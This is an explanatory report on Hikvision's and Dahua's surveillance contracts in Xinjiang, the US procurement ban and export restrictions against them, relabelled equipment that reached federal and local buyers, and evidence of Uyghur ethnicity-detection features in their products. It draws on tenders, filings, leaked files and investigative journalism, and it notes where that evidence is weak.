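# Hikvision and Dahua in Xinjiang, and the US restrictions on them

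## The two companies and their Xinjiang police contracts, 2016 to 2018

Hikvision and Dahua are the world's two largest manufacturers of video surveillance equipment. Both are based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and sell cameras and police software in more than 150 countries. In 2016 and 2017 they won contracts worth over a billion dollars to build and run surveillance systems for authorities in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2018 the United States barred federal agencies from buying their equipment. In 2019 it restricted exports to both companies, citing abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

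A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which has roots in military research, set up Hikvision in November 2001, according to Setiwaldi (2023) in *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project. Hikvision listed its shares in Shenzhen in 2010, but CETC kept control through a wholly owned subsidiary. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that Hikvision's chairman, Chen Zongnian, was also director of the founding institute and a member of China's national legislature. Hikvision (2019) reported revenue of 41.9 billion yuan for 2017 and 49.8 billion for 2018. Its *2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures* gives revenue of 92.5 billion yuan for 2025.

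Fu Liquan, his wife Chen Ailing and three partners founded Dahua as a private company in 2001. The couple still controlled it when Healy wrote in 2021, and state-owned enterprises then held 13.3 percent of the shares. GIT Security's *Dahua's 2017 FY Preliminary Earnings Estimate* (2018) gives preliminary 2017 revenue of 18.85 billion yuan, or 2.89 billion dollars. That was less than half of Hikvision's revenue.

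### The detention campaign and its police

From about 2017, Xinjiang's authorities put more than a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups into internment camps without trial. The government called the camps centres for "transformation through education" and justified its security measures by citing stabbings, bombings and riots that had killed hundreds of people across China. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that abuses in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

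Policing grew along with the camps. *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state* (Dooley, 2018), an investigation for the news agency AFP, cited an estimate by the researcher Adrian Zenz that security spending in Xinjiang nearly doubled in 2017, to more than 58 billion yuan, twice what the region spent on healthcare. The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau polices the whole region, with bureaus beneath it in each prefecture, city and county. Local governments bought much of the new equipment. They published tenders, which are requests for bids that list what the contractor must supply. These tenders are the main evidence of what Hikvision and Dahua agreed to do.

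IPVM, a Pennsylvania-based trade publication on video surveillance, found many of the contracts. Healy is its government director. Its founder owns all of it, and it takes no advertising or sponsorship. Its income comes mainly from the fees of more than 15,000 subscribers. IPVM also campaigns. It says it aims to expose unethical uses of surveillance, and Hikvision has accused it of bullying and of "opaque financial motives". The facts about the contracts depend little on IPVM's word, because AFP obtained the most detailed tender and both companies disclosed projects in their own filings, but IPVM's interpretations of what the contracts imply need more caution.

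### Hikvision's five contracts

Hikvision signed five large contracts in Xinjiang in 2017. All were build-operate-transfer deals, in which the company designs a system, finances much of it, builds it, and runs it for years before handing it to the government. The government repays the investment over time with an agreed return. Hikvision set up a local company for each project, and its annual report for 2021 still listed all five as subsidiaries. The contents, values and end dates below come from Healy's white paper *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses* (2022), and Hikvision's stakes in the local companies come from the annual report.

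| Place | Value (US$) | Main contents | Operation until | Hikvision's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi, High-tech Zone | 73 million | About 30,000 cameras, video analysis and data centres, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 | 90% |
| Yutian County | 58 million | "Safe city" policing system, mosque surveillance and video lectures | 2034 | 98% |
| Lop County | 55 million | County-wide surveillance, video monitoring and analysis centre | Not stated | 90% |
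| Pishan County | 53 million | County-wide face recognition, surveillance of a camp and of mosques | 2040 | 90% |
| Moyu County | 46 million | About 35,000 cameras, surveillance of 967 mosques and of camps | 2035 | 85% |

Urumqi is the regional capital. The four counties all lie in Khotan prefecture, in the heavily Uyghur south.

The five values add up to 285 million dollars, but Healy gives a total of about 275 million, or 1.86 billion yuan. Dooley gives 1.85 billion yuan, and IPVM has elsewhere rounded the total to 300 million dollars. Exchange rates probably explain most of the differences. At about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Dahua's 2017 results, 1.86 billion yuan is 285 million dollars. The total was small for Hikvision, at less than 5 percent of one year's revenue, and was spread over a decade or more.

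### Moyu County

The Moyu contract, for example, covered a poor rural county that Uyghurs call Qaraqash, which had about 530,000 people at the time. In the tender, which AFP obtained, officials wrote that "the religious atmosphere is thick" there and asked for around 35,000 cameras to watch schools, streets, offices and mosques, or about one camera for every 15 residents.

Much of the design was for mosques. Setiwaldi counts 4,835 cameras for them, or five for each of the 967 mosques. Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system* (2018) gave a much lower figure, but both figures could be right if each mosque was to have one face-recognition camera at its entrance and four ordinary cameras. The county also wanted video-conference equipment in the mosques so that its Ethnic Affairs Commission could deliver sermons to all of them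 from one studio. The cameras would let officials check that imams kept to the approved script.

The winning bidder also had to supply six video monitoring systems for the county's re-education centres. AFP found that the authorities had sent a fifth of the adults from one Moyu village to such centres. At the time, the Chinese government was still denying that the centres existed.

The contract was worth 309 million yuan, which the county could not easily have paid. In the first ten months of 2017, Moyu spent more than a billion yuan on public security, over three times its total revenue for those months. Dooley found that private investment covered around 85 percent of the deal and that the county promised Hikvision an annual return of 8 percent. If the return applied only to the private share, it came to about 21 million yuan a year. Officials hoped to raise the money from traffic fines,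 which the new cameras would increase.

Hikvision's stake in its Moyu project company is also 85 percent, which suggests that Hikvision put up the private money, although ownership and funding shares can differ. When AFP asked about the project in June 2018, a Hikvision representative said it was "continuing" and "secret".

### Dahua's five contracts

Dahua won more than Hikvision. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* (2018) valued its five projects at nearly a billion dollars in total. Setiwaldi's briefing on Dahua places them in Yarkant, Qiemo, Khotan, Kashgar and Shihezi and dates them to 2017. Dahua later dated them to 2016 and 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*, and some were still running when it announced its exit in 2024.

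Most of the money was for work in Yarkant County. In July 2017 Dahua disclosed to the Shenzhen stock exchange that it had won a contract there worth more than 4.3 billion yuan ($686 million). The term was ten years, one for construction and nine for operation. Dahua was to build a platform for sharing video across the county, "stability infrastructure" in the villages, and a set of convenience police stations. Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's top official, had thousands of these small street posts built. Uyghur and human rights groups regard them as posts for spying on the public.

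Yarkant had about 850,000 residents, so the contract came to about $807 per resident, compared with $87 in Moyu. IPVM suggests that the 2014 riots in Yarkant, in which at least 100 people died, may explain the difference. The Yarkant contract was worth more than a fifth of Dahua's 2017 revenue.

Dahua won contracts worth nearly a billion dollars, but it may never have received much of that money. Security projects in Xinjiang that relied on private finance reached at least 14.9 billion yuan in 2017, more than twelve times the 2016 figure. In April 2018, after Beijing had begun a national crackdown on local government debt, Xinjiang's government announced that it would suspend such projects, then quickly removed the notice from its website. By June, Dahua's work in Yarkant had stopped. The company told investors later that year that the project was on hold and "already halfway built". The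 contract total therefore overstates what Dahua had built by the end of 2018.

In 2017, Dahua and Leon Technology, a Xinjiang company, won a $61 million police contract in Qiemo County. They were to build the system in a year and operate it for nine. The county asked for police stations in towns and villages, checkpoints, data centres and mobile WiFi sniffers. Sniffers capture MAC addresses, the identifying codes that phones and laptops transmit when they look for a network. If a sniffer is next to a camera, police can match a code to a face over repeated sightings, then follow the person by phone even where the camera has no clear view. The tender shows only that the county ordered the sniffers. IPVM inferred that police would use them this way from the equipment and from Human Rights Watch's reporting on policing in Xinjiang.

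Dahua also expanded in Xinjiang. In August 2017 Fu Liquan attended the groundbreaking of a Dahua industrial park with centres for research, manufacturing, logistics and monitoring in Changji, a city about 25 miles west of Urumqi. Local media reported that the park would supply the technology needed for "ensuring stability in Xinjiang" and do custom research for Central Asia. Fu had told a business conference in 2015 that Dahua was already among the most important security suppliers in the Xinjiang market, and a year later he said it had more than 150 sales and service staff there. By 2021 Dahua had five subsidiaries in Xinjiang.

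### Who the customers were

Healy describes Hikvision's partners in the five projects as public security authorities. Dooley names the counties of Moyu and Yarkant as the contracting parties, and Dahua referred to local governments in its 2024 disclosure. These accounts can all be right, because a county's police bureau is part of the county government. Neither Healy nor Dooley names the regional Public Security Bureau as a party to any of the contracts.

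Agencies other than the police were also users. In Pishan the camp surveillance was for the county's Justice Bureau, and in Moyu the sermons were to come from the Ethnic Affairs Commission. In 2019 the United States added the regional public security bureau and its subordinates to its export blacklist alongside the two companies. These bureaus made up the police system that the projects served, but they were not exactly the same as the projects' customers.

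### Links to the camps

The wording of tenders is strong evidence that Hikvision agreed to equip camps. Pishan's contract documents include a monitoring system for the Justice Bureau's "Transformation Through Education Center", the official term for a camp, and Moyu's include the six systems already described. Healy counts Yutian as a third case, but that claim is less secure because his list of what the project contained mentions no camp.

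Other evidence shows Hikvision cameras in use at detention sites, but not who sold or ran them. The BBC filmed some at a camp in 2019, and a travel blogger recorded more in 2021 at several sites that journalists had identified from satellite images. Ovalbek Turdakun, a former detainee, has described a cell for 23 people with Hikvision cameras and a speaker. He said guards used the speaker to forbid conversation, and prisoners had to ask through it for permission to use the toilet.

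Healy concludes from the contracts that Hikvision directly operates the surveillance of camps and mosques. The contracts require it to operate the systems, but they don't show what its staff did from day to day. Staff may have maintained the cameras and servers without watching the footage.

Hikvision's presence in Xinjiang also went well beyond the five projects. In a later tender from the Aksu area, officials wrote that "most of" the region's county and city command centres for "stability maintenance" used Hikvision's platform. The officials had a reason to exaggerate, because they were justifying a purchase from Hikvision without competing bids, but they were also in a position to know which platform the centres used.

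### Links to the IJOP

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, is the data system that Xinjiang's police use to decide whom to investigate or detain. It takes in records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations and interviews, and matches them to residents' identity numbers. Buying more petrol than usual can trigger an alert, as can leaving home too often by the back door. The alert goes to a local police station or an officer's phone, and the officer finds and questions the person, who may be sent to a camp.

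CETC, Hikvision's parent, built the IJOP, but Hikvision's part in building it is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch reported that Hikvision won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the platform, including WiFi sniffers. In 2018 an Urumqi technology firm, Xinjiang Yuanjian Communication Technology, advertised for staff to work on a project with CETC and Hikvision, and mentioned the IJOP's rollout in 60 pilot counties in the same advertisement. The advertisement is weak evidence, and it does not make clear that the project was the IJOP. Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal in 2021 that Hikvision was not known to have worked with CETC on the design.

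Better evidence that Hikvision cameras fed the platform came in 2022 with the Xinjiang Police Files, tens of thousands of leaked police documents from 2017 and 2018. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) described IPVM's analysis of a case from Shufu County. A Hikvision camera, identified in the police record by its device number, read the licence plate of a Uyghur man's car. The IJOP matched the plate to his identity number, and an alert went to the nearest police station marking him for "immediate arrest" because he had links abroad. Shufu is not among the five places where Hikvision had its large contracts. The case shows that police there used Hikvision equipment to find people to arrest, but not that Hikvision ran the system or knew of the arrest.

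The evidence on Dahua is weaker. In 2018 IPVM looked for evidence that the company directly supplied either the camps or the IJOP and found none. A connection to the IJOP is plausible, because the sniffers in Qiemo collect the kind of data it uses, but no document in that investigation established one. IPVM also found no announcement by either company of a large new Xinjiang project in 2018. It suggested two explanations, the crackdown on debt and a wish to avoid publicity after foreign newspapers began writing about the region. If the wish to avoid publicity played a part, the lack of evidence linking Dahua to the camps is less informative, because the authorities and the companies were disclosing less by then.

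## The US procurement ban and the Entity List designation, 2018 to 2019

The first US measure against Hikvision and Dahua concerned cameras in American government buildings, not Xinjiang. Some federal agencies had been buying Hikvision's equipment because it was cheap. Mountain Home Air Force Base in Idaho, for example, paid $88,290 in 2016 for 189 Hikvision cameras in four dormitory buildings, according to IPVM's *Remove Dahua and Hikvision Gov Installs Required By US House Bill Ban*. Section 889 of the annual defence authorization act, which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018, barred such purchases. The response to Xinjiang came 14 months later, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to both companies.

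### Section 889

Part A of Section 889, which took effect on 13 August 2019, bars federal agencies from buying any equipment or service that uses the named companies' products as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with any company that uses such products, even if the company uses them only for work unrelated to the government.

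The ban covers systems that contain the companies' equipment as well as products sold under their names, as regulators explained in the July 2020 interim rule for Part B (reproduced in Justia, 2020). The standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), defines an essential component as one that a system needs to work properly. The clause exempts equipment that can neither route users' data nor make it visible, and the Director of National Intelligence can waive the ban for national security reasons.

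Contractors are mostly responsible for checking their own compliance. Each must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses by looking at information it already has. The clause expressly does not require an audit. A second interim rule required contractors to declare the result every year, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber* page on Section 889. A contractor that finds banned equipment during a contract has one business day to report it. Subcontractors must follow the Part A ban on supplying the equipment, but the Part B ban on using it applies only to the main contractor.

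The statute covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE whatever its purpose. It covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera only when the equipment serves one of four purposes: public safety, the security of government facilities, "physical security surveillance of critical infrastructure", or "other national security purposes". This plainly includes a Dahua camera at an air base gate but may not include one over the till in a contractor's staff canteen, although "public safety" is a broad phrase and a cautious contractor would remove the camera. *Telecommunications* (2026), a May report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the companies' equipment as covered without mentioning the four purposes.

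Congress's stated concern was spying. Vicky Hartzler, the Missouri Republican who helped write the amendment, said it would stop China from creating "a video surveillance network within federal agencies". According to GAO, an attacker who breaks into a camera over the internet can use it to move deeper into the agency's network. Security researchers had found serious flaws in both companies' cameras. But The Intercept (2021) noted that the US government had published no evidence that either company spied on its customers, and had not publicly accused either of building in secret access. The case for the ban therefore rested on what the Chinese government might be able to do with the cameras.

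IPVM read an earlier House version of the bill as requiring agencies to remove cameras they already had, with a waiver of up to two years for agencies that submitted a plan. The final law lets agencies keep using equipment they bought before the ban.

Section 889 is still in force in 2026, and the 13 March 2026 edition of the federal purchasing rules still contains the contract clause. On 23 June 2026 the council that writes those rules proposed moving the ban into a new chapter with other security prohibitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), the proposal would keep Parts A and B but narrow what counts as "use" under Part B. Selling, testing or maintaining the equipment would not count, nor would an employee's use of a personal device. The proposal would also widen the meaning of "produced" to cover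 a company that designed the equipment or licensed the technology to another manufacturer. Contractors would no longer make a separate declaration of compliance, because submitting an offer would count as one unless they disclosed otherwise.

### The Entity List rule of October 2019

The act of August 2018 also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which is the legal basis for the Commerce Department's export restrictions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Entity List, which names foreign parties. Suppliers need a licence to send these parties goods covered by US export rules. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese parties on 9 October 2019.

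Twenty of the 28 listed entities are police bodies: the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 bureaus beneath it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The 18 include the bureaus of Urumqi, Shihezi, Kashgar and Khotan, all places where Hikvision or Dahua had won contracts. The rule's summary mentions county bureaus, but the rule does not name those of Moyu and Yarkant counties, where the companies had two of their best-documented projects.

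The other eight are companies: Hikvision, Dahua, Xiamen Meiya Pico, Yixin, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which make face-recognition software.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

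The committee concluded that the police bodies were acting against US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" this. It found all 28 entities "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The published rule makes this finding for the group as a whole and cites no contract, camera or camp for Hikvision or Dahua. The committee had to base its decision on specific facts but did not publish them, so outsiders can test the finding only against other evidence, such as the tenders for mosque and camp surveillance. The government did not have to invite public comment first, and the rule took effect on the day it was published.

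The restrictions cover every item subject to US export rules, from advanced chips to office supplies. Suppliers need a licence to export an item from the United States, re-export it from another country, or transfer it within China. This applies whether the listed party is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Goods already on their way to a port of export on 9 October 2019 were exempt from the new requirement.

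Officials apply a presumption of denial to most items, including camera chips, storage drives and software for video analysis. They refuse a licence for these items unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant it. They review applications case by case only for a narrow group of products, mainly equipment for detecting explosives or for detecting and protecting against chemical, biological and radiological hazards.

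### How the two measures differ

| | Section 889 | Entity List designation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect US government systems from spying | Keep US goods from aiding abuses in Xinjiang |
| Who decided | Congress | A committee of government departments |
| Targets | Five Chinese companies and their affiliates | 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight companies |
| Who must comply | Federal agencies and their contractors | Anyone supplying goods under US export rules |
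| Direction of trade | From the companies to US government users | From suppliers to the companies |
| Way around it | Waiver | Export licence |

Section 889 bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision cameras, but it does not stop American companies from selling Hikvision the parts to make them. The Entity List restricts those sales, not federal purchases. The two measures are easy to confuse. 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras* gives the human rights finding as the reason for the purchasing ban, although the finding comes from the Entity List rule.

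A US chip maker needs an export licence to sell to Hikvision, which officials will probably refuse. Section 889 does not apply, even if the chip maker holds federal contracts, because selling parts to Hikvision is different from using Hikvision's products.

Hikvision may still get the chips despite a ban on direct sales. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that Hikvision was selling equipment with chips from the American company NVIDIA almost four years after the designation. NVIDIA told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". A distributor would also need a licence to pass US-controlled chips to Hikvision, even inside China, but US officials would find that sale harder to detect. Hikvision could also have used chips it bought before October 2019.

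A federal contractor with Dahua cameras in its office risks losing its government work under Part B. This applies even if the cameras have no connection with that work, but only if they serve one of the statute's four purposes. The Entity List doesn't prohibit the contractor from buying or using the cameras, but the contractor would need an export licence to send a broken one back to Dahua in China for repair.

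A county that buys Hikvision cameras with its own money breaks neither rule, but it may not spend federal funds on them. The city of Modesto, California, used federal money for Hikvision thermal scanners on its buses, then moved the cost to another budget after learning that this was prohibited. State law may also limit what a county can buy. As of October 2022, only Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont had passed such limits, some of which had loopholes, according to Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022).

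A household that buys a Hikvision camera also breaks neither rule. It may have trouble finding one, because US communications regulators have since restricted the companies' products separately. Mullick (2026) reported in *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports* that the regulators extended an import ban to older Hikvision models in June 2026.

### Federal purchases after the ban

Federal agencies kept buying the companies' equipment after August 2019, often under other brand names. The Intercept and IPVM examined purchase records and found such purchases by the Army, Navy, Air Force, Department of Veterans Affairs and Office of the Secretary of Defense. IPVM identified the real manufacturers by comparing the cameras and their software with Hikvision and Dahua models, and sometimes by taking cameras apart. A camera sold under the name of the US defence contractor Honeywell matched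 a Dahua model and contained a processor made by Huawei.

In May 2020 the Air Force bought cameras under the Lorex brand. Dahua had owned Lorex since 2018, so the ban covered it as an affiliate. Fox Business' *U.S. government purchased Chinese technology despite ban* reported that at least three federal agencies had bought from Lorex. The Air Force also bought two Hikvision systems in 2019. It said it had bought them before the ban took effect, but the records date the purchase more than a month after. The seller said the equipment was being destroyed and that it had offered a full refund.

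Not every purchase was clearly illegal. In September 2020 the Army bought a Dahua video recorder, sold under the Amcrest brand, to store footage of fish at a site in Washington state. Amcrest said its products did not comply with the act, but counting fish is hard to fit into any of the four purposes the act covers. The investigation documented individual purchases and did not estimate their total value.

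Some sellers lied about where their products came from. In November 2019, federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with passing off Chinese security equipment as its own. It had sold at least $20.7 million of equipment to US government customers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Aventura Technologies, which supplies US military, charged with selling illegal Chinese surveillance*. Most of those sales came before the ban, so the total does not measure how much sellers evaded the ban. The company pleaded guilty in March 2024, and all seven people charged have also pleaded guilty, according to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation*. Treasury officials told GAO that they had learned through the investigation that there were banned cameras in their own buildings.

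A Defense Department inventory suggests how much equipment a search by brand can miss. In 2019 the department found just over 300 surveillance devices from the five named companies on its network. When it added devices from their affiliates, and from other companies that had disclosed selling covered products, the count rose to about 1,500. More than 40 percent of the 300 were in secure spaces. The department also found more than 1,000 devices from the five companies that were not connected to its main network. In 2021 officials discussed what to do about the networked devices but could not agree, and they took no further action at the time.

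By December 2025, a new scan had found only three banned devices on the department's network. The number of banned devices probably did fall, because outdoor cameras last only about five years and the department can't renew service contracts for banned ones. But the two counts are not comparable. GAO had asked for a search covering only the five named companies, because no complete public list of their affiliates exists, and the scan covered only the outer edge of the network.

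The best evidence that the ban worked has a similar problem. A second 2026 report, GAO's *Telecommunications* of September, found that federal spending with the five companies fell after the ban took effect and was zero in three of the fiscal years through 2025. Nearly 90 percent of companies with active federal contracts declared that they did not use the equipment. The spending figures count money paid to the five companies, so they would miss a Dahua camera an agency bought from an American reseller. The declarations depend on contractors knowing what they own and reporting it honestly.

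According to *The Compliance System That Runs on Trust* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that contracting officers don't regularly verify the declarations at the Defense Department or the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing. GSA identified about 700 affiliates of the five companies but did not give the list to other agencies. GAO confirms that the two agencies do not widely share what they know about affiliates, and it recommended that they start.

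### Local purchases after the ban

Local governments bought this equipment far more openly, and mostly legally. NTD's *Blacklisted Chinese Surveillance Equipment Companies Secure Regional US Governments as Customers* (2021) reported that IPVM had found more than 300 public bodies that bought Hikvision or Dahua equipment between August 2019 and May 2021. The pandemic drove some of the largest purchases. Baldwin County's school district in Alabama spent more than $1 million on 144 Hikvision thermal cameras to screen people for fever at 48 schools. Modesto's school district spent $256,500 on eight Dahua cameras and related equipment. Kern County, California, bought cameras for its probation department, and a county official told the news site TechCrunch that he was "not familiar at all" with the human rights concerns about Hikvision.

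In a broader count, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 1,681 state and local bodies in 49 states bought equipment or services from the five companies between 2015 and 2021, in nearly 5,700 transactions. StateScoop put the total value at about $45 million, or roughly $27,000 per body. These figures include phones and radios as well as cameras, and purchases made before the ban, so they cannot show how much local governments spent on Hikvision and Dahua after 2019.

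It may also miss relabelled equipment. On 4 January 2024, federal prosecutors announced charges against Tamer Zakhary, head of the New Jersey camera company Packetalk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Camera Company CEO Charged in $35 Million Fraud Scheme* (2024). They alleged that he sold at least $35 million of equipment to public agencies in the state by falsely claiming that it complied with Section 889, and that more than $15 million of this was federal money. Some of the cameras were Dahua models with new colours and no logo, according to 404 Media, which matched pictures in the complaint to Dahua's website. The complaint also quotes emails in which a Dahua employee warned Zakhary about limits on using Dahua products in federally funded projects.

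The $35 million covers all the equipment, not just the Dahua cameras, and some of the sales may fall outside the years that CSET studied. Even so, one seller's alleged sales in one state come close to CSET's national total. A purchase record that lists only a Packetalk camera would not identify Dahua as the maker, so the true national total is probably higher than CSET's.

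## Evidence of ethnicity detection and the companies' denials, 2017 onwards

The Entity List rule cited no product made by Hikvision or Dahua. The most specific public evidence that their products singled out Uyghurs comes from the companies' own web pages, code and manuals. This evidence concerns ethnicity detection software, which assigns a face in a video image to an ethnic category, such as Uyghur or Han. Both companies deny selling such software, though the wording of their denials has changed.

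### How the software works

Developers collect thousands of face images, label each one by ethnicity, and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns which visual patterns separate the groups. The classifier then assigns each new face to a category, usually with a score for how likely it is to be right. The system stores the result with the image, alongside other attributes such as sex, age and whether the person wears glasses.

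Police can then search the stored results. A 2019 patent application by SenseTime, one of the face-recognition companies on the Entity List, gives the example of a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". Police can also set the system to alert them whenever the classifier puts a passer-by in a chosen category. Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal about a January 2018 Huawei test report in which a "Uyghur alarm" in Megvii's software passed its test on Huawei equipment.

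Face recognition compares a face with stored photographs to identify the person, whereas an ethnicity classifier needs no stored photograph of the person and gives no name. Healy points out that developers have to build the classifier separately, probably with thousands of hours of labelling, so a company would not get one just by selling face recognition. Police who have already identified someone have little use for the classifier, because Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, as IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* notes. It is most useful when police have no match, for example because a visitor's photograph is not in the local database.

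Hikvision may have had images labelled in Xinjiang. Job advertisements from 2017 to 2019 offered work at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute" inside a People's Armed Police camp in Urumqi. The jobs were open only to Han applicants, and one advertisement described the work as "labeling image or video samples". When IPVM asked about the advertisements in 2020, Hikvision said it had no research institute in Xinjiang, it had not approved the advertisements, and the jobs were meant to serve commercial customers. Healy acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows which products the labelling was for.

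### Hikvision's products and statements

Hikvision showed the function publicly at its AI Cloud World Summit, held in Hangzhou on 30 and 31 March 2018 with more than 2,000 participants. The company played a video in which software labelled people as belonging to an "ethnic minority" or not, without naming the minority. IPVM reported on the demonstration in May, and by late June that part was missing from the video on the summit's website, according to Security Today's *AI, Racial Profiling Put Credibility at Risk* (2018). Hikvision declined to comment.

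In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Hikvision had offered a minority recognition function but had begun phasing it out in 2018. Healy later attributed this claim to Hikvision, but IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* shows that the newspaper had attributed it to an unnamed person.

That same month, Hikvision's Chinese website was advertising a camera that could classify people by "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)" and by skin colour. Hikvision claimed accuracy of "no less than 90%" for these attributes and for glasses, masks, caps and beards. IPVM found the page in November 2019, a month after the United States put Hikvision on the Entity List. Hikvision declined to comment and deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it. IPVM found no other camera from a Chinese manufacturer that was explicitly advertised as recognising Uyghurs.

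Hikvision first acknowledged the function in June 2020, in a statement to the Danish newspaper Politiken. It said the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group", that a firmware update had removed it, and that current products no longer had it. Firmware is the software built into a camera, so the statement implies that the function had been in finished products, not only in a demonstration. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a page that named Uyghurs. IPVM suggested that Hikvision might have meant only the general "ethnic minority" function shown in 2018, in which case Uyghur recognition might not have been removed. Hikvision would not clarify and gave Politiken no proof of the removal.

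Healy found another example on the product page for Hikvision's DeepinMind server, which analyses video from many cameras. The page listed "whether it is a minority group" as an attribute, with the possible values "unknown, yes, no". Hikvision first posted the page in 2020. Healy doesn't give the month, so the page may be older than the statement to Politiken, but the archived copy dates from ten months later, in April 2021.

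In July 2022 Hikvision again said that it had stopped supplying the function, according to The China Project. That December, officials in Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, signed a $6 million surveillance contract that specified Hikvision equipment. The 85-page document, which IPVM obtained, listed Uyghur detection as part of the "standard configuration" of Hikvision's DS-1F0100-AI analysis software, according to Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance*.

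The system was to run on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia said the project might be using recycled chips. In 2019, IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* had already identified at least eight Chinese police projects that required Nvidia and Intel chips for Uyghur detection. Intel condemned the use and said it had not known about it.

The Register described the $6 million as a payment to Hikvision, but The China Project corrected its own article to say that the county had not awarded the contract directly to Hikvision. The contract is therefore evidence of what a Hikvision product could do, or at least what the county expected it to do, but it does not show that Hikvision dealt with the county.

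In October 2023 IPVM found ethnicity detection in the programming guide for iSecure Center, a Hikvision platform that business partners use to set up services such as parking management, fever screening and face analysis. The guide included the question "are they an ethnic minority" and the code "isEthnic", which programmers would use to request the answer. After IPVM asked about the entry on 20 October, Hikvision deleted it and did not reply, according to Rollet and Kashga (2023), in *China*.

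Three weeks later Hikvision issued its broadest denial. Its *Partner Letter* (2023), dated 10 November, told business partners that the company "does not offer ethnic minority recognition or analysis technology" in any product. Hikvision was responding to a different story, after IPVM asked about a project at Minjiang University in Fujian province that included "fasting month" alerts for ethnic minority students. Hikvision confirmed that a subsidiary was the general contractor but said that it and the university had dropped the alerts during the tender process. According to Mendoza (2023), the alerts were to use students' dining records, not their faces.

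Hikvision probably kept ethnicity detection in some products sold in China after 2018. A product page, a contract and a programming guide that referred to it all surfaced after the supposed phase-out, and they covered three different products. Hikvision could argue that these references were leftovers, since companies copy old product text and programming guides can list functions that no longer work. That might explain one outdated page, but it is a weaker explanation for all three documents. An independent test of Hikvision's current software could settle whether the function is still there, but the company has not published one.

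### Dahua's products and statements

The first evidence on Dahua came in November 2020, when the software engineer Serge Bazanski examined a development kit that the company had posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Outside programmers use such kits to write software that works with Dahua's cameras. In the section for attributes that video analysis could recognise, Bazanski found the line "EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR = 1". Uyghur was the only ethnicity named. Dahua removed the code. When the South China Morning Post asked about it, the company denied that anything it sold had an "ethnicity-focused recognition function".

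Bazanski thought it unlikely that the code defined a category without a working classifier behind it, though this is possible. Bazanski told Borak in *Chinese surveillance giant expanding in the US attracts scrutiny* that developers usually set such kits "in stone" and that "you don't put things there accidentally or just in case".

In February 2021, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* described stronger evidence, from documents that IPVM had found on Dahua's product support site. The documents, about Dahua's police software, referred repeatedly to a "real-time warning for Uighurs". The warning needed equipment that could "support reporting Uyghur attributes", which suggests that the classifier ran on certain cameras or servers and sent its result to the police platform.

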